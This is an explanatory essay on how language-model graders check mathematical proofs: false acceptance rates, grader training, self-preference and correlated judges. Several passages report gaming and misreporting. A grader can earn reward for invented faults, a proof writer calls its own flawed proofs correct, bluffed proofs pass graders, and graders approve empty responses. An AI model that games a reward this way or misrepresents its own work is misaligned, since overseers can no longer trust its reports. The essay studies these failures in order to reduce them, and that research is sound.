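A strict grader makes the loop run longer, but the proof it finally accepts is more likely to be correct. Rejecting a correct proof does much less harm than accepting a flawed one, because after a rejection the system writes another draft, which is often better, while an acceptance ends the search. The system also keeps its best drafts and returns one of them if nothing passes, so it may still return a correct proof that the grader rejected.

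The figures in the last two columns are only approximate. If the grader tends to repeat its verdict on the same proof, three checks help less than the calculation assumes. The published error rates also count 6 out of 7 as a pass, while the system requires 7 on each of three checks. Dang and colleagues report that the strict grader worked better in their system than the version with sample attempts, but they don't say by how much. ProofAutoGrader was not a realistic alternative because it needs a reference solution.

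The paper also warns against using a grader's marks to measure progress, because a promising new idea can lower the mark by exposing new difficulties. Its system therefore uses the mark only to break ties and to stop when a proof earns full marks three times. The writer receives a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions.

### Proving or refuting a lemma outside its proof

To escape a well, Dang and colleagues take doubtful claims out of the proof that depends on them. When no draft passes, their system picks up to three claims that the best drafts rely on and turns each into a separate problem. Fresh copies of the writer, which don't see the original proof, try to prove both the claim and its negation. If the grader accepts a proof of only one, the system stores the result and gives it to the next round of writers. Otherwise the claim stays unresolved.

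From the flawed proof about primes, the system might extract the claim that every number above 1 with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. The claim is one of five steps in the proof and looks plausible there. Once it is extracted, a writer that has to prove its negation needs only one counterexample, such as 21. The counterexample would show the next round of writers that this approach fails, whereas a grader's comment that the step lacks a reason might have led them to invent one.

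Dang and colleagues tested the whole stage by removing it. The reduced system could still write, grade and revise. It could use up to about 2.1 million tokens on each problem, as many as the full system used on its hardest problem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reduced system scored 34.3% on the 30 hard problems, compared with 55% for the full system.

ProofAutoGrader graded both versions, and scores vary from run to run. Ten runs of the system with Gemini 3.0 Flash gave a 95% interval of 49.1% to 56.1% for the average score, so single runs have a standard deviation of about 5 points. If runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro vary about as much, the 20.7-point gap is roughly three times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. The stage therefore almost certainly raises ProofAutoGrader's scores.

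It is less clear that the benefit comes from hiding the original proof. Dang and colleagues tested this separately with 73 extracted claims. Without the original problem and drafts, the system settled 30 claims, meaning its grader accepted a proof of the claim or of its negation. With that material added to the prompt, it settled 25. They emphasize that 20 of the 30 claims settled without the added material were no longer settled with it.

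That comparison is misleading because the reverse also happened. Ten claims were settled both times, 20 only without context, and 15 only with it. If context made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would still arise by chance about half the time. Dang and colleagues note that the test also lacked a control with unrelated text of the same length, and "settled" means only that the system's own grader accepted the argument. The larger gain could come mostly from splitting up the problem, or from trying to refute claims as well as prove them.

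A grader isn't independent of the writer if both are the same model, even when the grader runs in a fresh call. *QED* (2026), which describes another proof-writing system, reports that separate calls to one model still led to more false acceptances, so the system's developers made the grading stage more independent.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its grader

Another approach is to train a better grader. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that learned to write proofs using marks from a trained grader.

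They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Experts marked a sample of the proofs with 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader then learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. It had to summarize the faults in a proof and give it a mark. If the experts' mark was $s$ and the grader's was $s'$, the reward was

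$$1-|s'-s|.$$

This reward ignores the criticisms, so a grader that gave a worthless proof a 0 because of an imaginary fault would earn the full reward. Training could teach the grader to guess which proofs are bad and invent reasons afterwards. Invented faults would be particularly harmful in a revision loop, where the writer would try to repair steps that were already correct.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check the criticisms. Experts rated the first grader's analyses, and the second model learned to judge whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the mark. Its rating $m$, between 0 and 1, then became part of the grader's reward:

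$$(1-|s'-s|)\times m.$$

With this reward, a grader that gives the right mark gets nothing if its criticisms are worthless. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed equally accurate. But the same model supplied both the reward and the ratings, so part of the increase may reflect criticisms that suit that model without being better.

The proof writer had a similar weakness. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader could easily find flaws. So they made it write an assessment after each proof and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A worthless proof gets 0 if the writer calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the writer identifies the failure and explains it well. A correct proof with a sound assessment gets 1.

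These incentives depend on accurate grading, because the writer can earn both parts of the reward if the grader passes a bluffed proof. As the writer improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, so the grader needs new training examples.

In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues produced these examples without human markers. The grader analysed each new proof many times, and further checks confirmed or dismissed the faults it reported. A proof got a low mark if the checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave it that mark, and full marks if no analysis found a genuine fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures. An error that every analysis missed would enter the training data in a proof labelled correct, and the next grader would learn to accept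 it.

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds and stops when one passes all 64 checks. If the verdicts were independent, a flawed proof that passed 90% of single checks would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. Even a small false rejection rate would matter, since a correct proof that failed 1% of single checks would pass all 64 only 53% of the time.

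Experts found that the system completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Shao and colleagues report that its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that it typically identified the real faults in its proofs of the others. They don't report how often a flawed proof passed all 64 checks.

### False acceptance rates in 2026

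Papers on later systems do report such figures. Kong and colleagues trained an open model with 35 billion parameters in much the same way, including a reward for sound criticisms. They tested it on 94 proofs held out from training. Rows two to six each add one change to the row above.

| Grader | Flawed proofs passed | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 32.7% | 34.5% |
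| Reward for the criticisms too | 27.9% | 33.9% |
| More expert-marked proofs | 20.2% | 43.2% |
| More correct proofs | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| All eight checks must pass | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, for comparison | 20.0% | 36.8% |

Rewarding the criticisms reduced false acceptance by 4.8 percentage points, or fewer than five proofs in a test of this size. The other changes had larger effects. Adding more expert-marked proofs made the grader much stricter, because most of those proofs were flawed. Adding repaired proofs as correct examples reversed most of the resulting false rejections. The training proofs came from the benchmark's own problems, so the grader may do worse on new problems.

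The lowest false acceptance rate comes from *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Its system, based on NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system uses DeepSeekMath-V2's search method with several versions of Nemotron. One version was trained further by imitating another model's proofs and analyses, and another by reinforcement learning. These two versions each check a draft eight times, and the system accepts the draft only if all 16 checks give it full marks.

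The team compared this rule with others on 300 proofs for 30 practice problems:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Flawed proofs passed | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 8 of 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained model, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation-trained model, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained models, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained models, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
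| Both trained models, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The standard model accepted almost a third of the flawed proofs all eight times it graded them, which again suggests that a grader's errors repeat. The two trained models partly compensated for each other, since one rejected six of the eight flawed proofs that the imitation-trained model accepted.

Moshkov and colleagues tolerate losing four out of five correct proofs for the same reason as Dang and colleagues. A rejected proof usually stays in the pool for revision, while a wrongly accepted one ends the search.

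The labels in this test came from a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, so accepting a proof with an error that the jury missed would count as correct. Still, the results illustrate the effect of selection. The system wrote at least 384 drafts for each of the 30 problems, more than 11,000 overall, and accepted 25. The jury gave full marks to 23 of these and took a point off another over a formality. A counterexample refuted the answer in the last one. So a false acceptance rate near 1% still left one seriously wrong proof among 25. All three versions of the model had given that proof full marks in all 24 of their checks.

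Filtering out false alarms can keep a stricter rule from rejecting so many correct proofs. In Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, one agent searches for errors in the whole proof and in progressively smaller pieces of it. A second agent decides whether each proposed error is imaginary, minor or serious, and OSVerify rejects the proof if this agent confirms a serious error. The first agent can search aggressively because the second checks its criticisms before every verdict, whereas DeepSeek's second model checks criticisms during training.

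Nie and colleagues compared this with voting on three sets of proofs, using the fairly weak gpt-oss-120B for every role. They adjusted each method so that it rejected at most 5% of correct proofs. The table shows how many flawed proofs still passed.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 checks | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
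| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

OSVerify roughly halved false acceptance on the first two sets and reduced it by about a third on research problems. Each set contains only 35 to 50 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allowed only one or two false rejections. The team also chose the cut-offs using the same proofs, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with stronger models. Liu and two colleagues had an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in twelve rounds of checking it. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places in the proof, and it also suggested repairs. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and chose the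 example, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

False acceptances do more damage in systems that build on their own lemmas. Liu describes one called Danus, in which several agents share a collection of statements that a grader has accepted. In one run on a matroid problem, the collection grew to 3,157 statements, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. If each accepted statement independently had a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all 499 were true would be less than 1%. Danus can withdraw a false statement and everything that depends on it, but only if something detects the error. Its successor, Pharos, gives stronger models fewer and harder statements to prove. In a run on an algebraic geometry problem, it accepted 273 statements and used only 4 in the final proof. With the same 1% error rate, the chance that all four were true would be about 96%, although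 each would have a longer proof for the grader to check.

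## Whether graders and proof writers make the same mistakes

Many proof-writing systems use the same model, or two closely related models, to write and to grade. Whether a different grader would catch more errors depends on why graders pass flawed proofs. Step 3 of the flawed proof about primes can illustrate the three main explanations.

A grader might accept the false claim that a number with remainder 1 must have a prime factor with remainder 1 for any of three reasons. The grader and the writer may both treat the claim as true. The grader may be unable to work out whether it is true, and pass what it can't refute. Or the grader may hardly check the claim because the step is fluent and looks like one from a textbook.

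A grader may miss errors because it shares the writer's false beliefs, because it lacks the ability to solve the problem, or because it tends to approve polished text. Only the first explanation predicts that a model will grade proofs by itself and related models less accurately than equally hard proofs by others. "Equally hard" has to mean hard for that particular grader, because a model that is weak at geometry will write flawed geometry proofs and also have trouble grading them, even if it holds no false belief. If the cause is lack of ability, missed errors should concentrate on problems the grader can't solve. If the grader tends to approve polished text, such text should pass whatever its content and whoever wrote it.

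### Models grading their own proofs

In the Open Proof Corpus, four models both wrote proofs and judged them. Dekoninck and colleagues found that all except Qwen3 were less accurate when judging their own proofs. The last two columns below are simple averages of the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy on its own proofs | Its accuracy on the other three models' proofs | The other three models' accuracy on its proofs |
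|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 84.2% |

The last column hardly varies, so no model's proofs were especially hard for the others to judge. On average, models were 3.9 percentage points less accurate on their own proofs than on other models' proofs. There is also a faint sign of a family effect between o3 and o4-mini, which both come from OpenAI. Each was least accurate on its own proofs and second least accurate on the other's, but the second gap is only about a point.

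The published margins of error are 3 to 5 points, which would require around 250 separate proofs per figure. The test set had only 292 proofs by six models, so the real margins are probably wider. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognize their own mistakes. This goes slightly beyond the data, because rejecting correct proofs also lowers a model's accuracy. Either lack of ability or shared beliefs could explain the result, since a model's flawed proofs are mostly on problems it couldn't solve.

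*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports similar figures for two of these models. o3 was right about 81% of its own proofs and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while Gemini was right about 91% of its own and 89% of o3's. The paper sees no evidence of self-evaluation bias in this, although o3's gap is as large as in the Open Proof Corpus. It also proposes a more suitable measure, the difference in false acceptance:

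$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{flawed, own}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{flawed, other}).$$

Hard2Verify has human marks on every step, which make it possible to compare how well models catch their own errors and those of other models. The results mostly count against the idea that graders miss errors because they share the proof writer's mistaken beliefs. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, and did better on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 caught a larger share of errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. The simplest explanation is that Gemini's errors were subtler than Claude's.

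Gemini passed 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. This could be bias towards its own work, but it could also be that a model follows its own way of arguing more easily.

### Favouring relatives

The largest reported bias towards proofs by models from the grader's own company comes from *Proof or Bluff?* by Petrov and colleagues. In that paper, o4-mini gave proofs by OpenAI models 41.3% more points than the experts did. Claude 3.7, which comes from a different company, gave them 8.1% more, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model like o4-mini, gave them 3.7% fewer. If coming from the same company were the cause, o3-mini should have shown the same bias as o4-mini.

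The totals in the paper's score table make the contrast look smaller. For each grader, we can subtract the experts' total for a set of six proofs from the grader's total and average the excess within each group of writers:

| Grader | Excess for the four OpenAI models | Excess for the seven others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 16.0 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| o3-mini | 15.3 | 13.5 | 1.9 |

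By this measure, Claude 3.7 favoured OpenAI's models nearly as much as o4-mini did, and o3-mini's small bias is in the opposite direction to the published percentage. Some feature of the OpenAI proofs, such as their style, may have raised their marks from all three graders. The two groups' proofs also differed in quality, which affects how far a grader can over-mark them. These effects are hard to separate with only eleven writers and six problems.

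The best-controlled test on real proofs, a regression in *QEDBENCH*, found that graders showed little favouritism towards proofs from their own model family. The regression adjusts for the experts' score, each grader's strictness and the difficulty of the proof. The largest same-family effect was 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, for Gemini. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the only model that both wrote and graded proofs. Experts failed only about 14% of its proofs, so an average over all proofs could hide a larger effect on flawed ones.

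*Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) measured false acceptance directly, on proofs that programs written in Rust behave correctly. The graders decided whether a model's proof was equivalent to a known one. GPT-5.2 made no false acceptances for any model family, and GPT-5 mini's false-acceptance rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for its own family than for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were also stricter with their own families. Judging whether a proof is equivalent to a known one is easier than judging whether it is correct without one, so these results only partly apply to ordinary proofs.

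### Own errors are a biased sample

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of self-grading, grading within a model family and grading across families. They had 21 trained models from four families solve problems from nine test sets and grade the answers. The test sets included grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Grading helped most when the grader came from a different family than the solver, and least when a model graded its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

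Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the solutions into numerical vectors and comparing the vectors' directions. Graders accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. They conclude that models are biased towards solutions resembling their own.

But shared difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose a strong model can solve 80 of 100 questions and a weak one can solve 40 of those 80. As a grader, the strong model passes 10% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 60% of wrong answers to questions it can't, whoever wrote them. Its own 20 wrong answers are all on questions that it can't solve, so it passes 60% of them. The weak model has 60 wrong answers, and the strong model can solve 40 of those questions. It therefore passes

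$$\frac{40 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.6}{60} \approx 27\%$$

of the weak model's wrong answers. The strong model seems to be more than twice as lenient with itself, although authorship made no difference. Similar models tend to fail on the same questions, so the link between similarity and false acceptance has the same problem.

The sample is even more biased when models check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. So when Qwen3 gives a wrong answer, it has usually checked its work once and missed the error. A second check by the same model is likely to miss many of the same errors, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from grading themselves.

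To deal with this problem, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, held the question fixed. A model compares two responses to the same question, one of which is its own and is worse than the other. The team records the probability that the model prefers its own response. They then replace that response with one by another model that is also worse than the alternative, and subtract:

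$$\Delta = P(\text{prefers own bad response}) - P(\text{prefers another model's bad response}).$$

If the model is simply unsure about the question, both probabilities will be high and $\Delta$ will be close to zero. On reading-comprehension questions, for example, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong response with an average probability of 35.3%, but its average $\Delta$ was only 6.5 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average $\Delta$ was negative.

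Roytburg and colleagues reexamined four earlier studies of self-preference, covering 16 models and nine datasets, including MATH. On average, uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the model showed no bias or a bias against its own work. Some self-preference remained, and it was substantial for a few models. On open-ended instructions, Gemma 2 9B still preferred its own worse responses by 22.9 points.

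This is the strongest evidence that shared difficulty explains most of what looks like favouritism. However, it doesn't come from proofs, and the graders chose between two responses rather than passing or failing one. The test also can't detect a misconception that the grader and both writers share, because the grader will accept both bad responses equally often and $\Delta$ will be zero.

### Approval of whatever reads well

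*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how lenient language models are as judges, in a test that involved code rather than proofs. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. They recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and only about 7.5% of it was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

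Some proof graders are about that lenient, including GPT-4.1 when it grades single steps in Hard2Verify. But GPT-5 caught most of the wrong steps in the same test, so the 96% and 25% shouldn't be taken as typical of proof grading.

Pandit and colleagues also note that in Hard2Verify, the graders that passed nearly every step were roughly the models least able to solve hard problems. This suggests that graders often pass steps because they are unable to find the errors. A weak grader will pass nearly everything if it passes every step in which it finds no fault.

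The clearest evidence that graders approve responses without checking them comes from responses with no content. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of the errors that automatic checkers make in training. In one of these studies, graders saw responses consisting of only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a generic opening phrase. Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. A grader can reject such a response without solving the problem, and the response contains no mistaken belief that the grader could share.

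Another study in the survey used a process reward model to train a solver. When the researchers rephrased the solver's responses, 43% of its gain in reward vanished, so much of the gain had depended on wording. These are mostly older models, and o1's low rate suggests that reasoning models are much less likely to accept empty answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model that was too strict, passing only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

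Another result in the survey fits a lack of ability better than a bias toward fluent text. One grader without reference answers caught 68% of errors when the solver was weak and 17% when it was strong. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. A grader that simply approved of fluent text would not have rejected about half of the correct responses to hard problems, so it seems this grader couldn't tell which responses to those problems were correct.

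### What a second grader adds

If graders fail for different reasons, combining them should catch more errors. Suppose two graders each pass a share $f$ of flawed proofs, and $r$ is the correlation between their verdicts on those proofs. The share that both pass is

$$f^2 + r f(1-f).$$

If $f = 0.3$ and the verdicts are independent, so that $r = 0$, both graders pass 9% of flawed proofs. If $r = 0.6$, both pass $0.09 + 0.6 \times 0.21$, or about 22%. The second grader then removes only 28% of the first grader's false acceptances, instead of 70%.

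With more than two graders, the answer depends on more than $r$. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a simple model in which every item has its own probability that a judge is right, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It predicted the accuracy of majority votes to within 2 percentage points on tasks other than proofs. If we apply the same model to flawed proofs, the chance that all $k$ graders pass one is

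$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{fs+i}{s+i}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{r}-1.$$

For $f = 0.3$ this gives:

| Graders that must all pass the proof | Independent | $r = 0.44$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 13% | 18% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 5% | 11% |

Gupta and Joshi repeat a finding that nine leading models used as judges carry about two effective votes. The original study is by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families. For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, then calculated the average correlation $r$ between pairs of judges. The number of effective votes among $n$ judges is

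$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

This formula comes from the variance of an average. If a single vote has variance $v$, the average of $n$ votes with correlation $r$ has variance $v\,(1+(n-1)r)/n$, the same as an average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes. Nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes when $1 + 8r = 4.5$, so $r$ is about 0.44. Kohli measured this on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. On the main task, $r$ was 0.39 and the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges can't raise the total above $1/r$, or about 2.6 votes.

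"Two effective votes" therefore describes how noisy the average vote is, not how many independent graders would accept the same share of flawed proofs. In the table above, nine graders with $r = 0.44$ unanimously accept 5% of flawed proofs, while two independent graders both accept 9%. Kohli's correlation also combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but the relevant correlation for filtering out flawed proofs is the one among flawed proofs alone.

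Kohli's tasks didn't involve proofs either. In the main one, judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44 and pairs from different families 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with ten open models, which together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Neither model family nor prompt style offered a simple explanation for the shared errors. So if models share false beliefs, they seem to share them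 widely rather than mainly within families.

A correlation alone doesn't show whether beliefs or difficulty are responsible. Suppose half of all flawed proofs are easy to grade and half are hard, and every grader passes 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each grader then passes 30% overall. Even if the graders are independent on each proof, the correlation between two graders' decisions across all the proofs is $0.25^2/0.21$, or about 0.30, because some proofs are harder than others.

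Kohli tried to remove this effect by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Independent judges with the same error rates in each group would have reached a majority-vote accuracy of about 94%, but the real panel reached 72%. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. However, items that divide people aren't necessarily hard for models. The judges also often made the same wrong choice, which is better evidence of shared beliefs. When all nine were wrong, about half of the errors were verdicts of "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of items.

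A little evidence suggests that correlations can be much lower on proofs. In tests by Moshkov and colleagues, 1.1% of flawed proofs were accepted by both trained graders. If the graders' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.6%. That implies a correlation of only about 0.08, even though both graders came from the same original model. But the 1.1% represents just two proofs, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5. If the low figure is right, training graders differently can make their errors more independent, even within one model family.

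### Separating shared beliefs from shared difficulty

None of these studies rules out shared beliefs on proofs. A better experiment would start with problems that two models have both repeatedly failed to solve, and collect a flawed proof of each problem from each model. Experts would identify the false claim on which each proof depends. Both models would then grade both proofs of each problem, which keeps the problem the same and ensures that neither grader can solve it.

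The experimenters would also take each false claim out of its proof, as Dang and colleagues' system does with doubtful claims, and ask the grader several times whether it is true. Finally, a third model would rewrite each proof in plain, terse prose without changing the argument. The explanations predict different results:

| Test | Shared beliefs | Lack of ability | General approval |
|---|---|---|---|
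| Flawed proofs by A and B, graded by A | A passes more of its own, unless B has the same beliefs | No difference | No difference |
| False claim on its own | Grader consistently calls it true | Verdicts vary between attempts | Grader often calls it false |
| Proof rewritten in plain prose | Still passes | Little change | Passes less often |

Asking about the claim on its own matters most because it can detect a belief that every model shares, which the comparison between A's proofs and B's can't do.

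The experiment would need roughly 800 pairs of flawed proofs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the rates at which a grader passes its own flawed proofs and another model's. A 4-point difference is about the size of the average gap in the Open Proof Corpus. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 130 pairs. These estimates assume that the grader passes about 30% of flawed proofs and that its verdicts on two proofs of the same problem have a correlation of 0.6.
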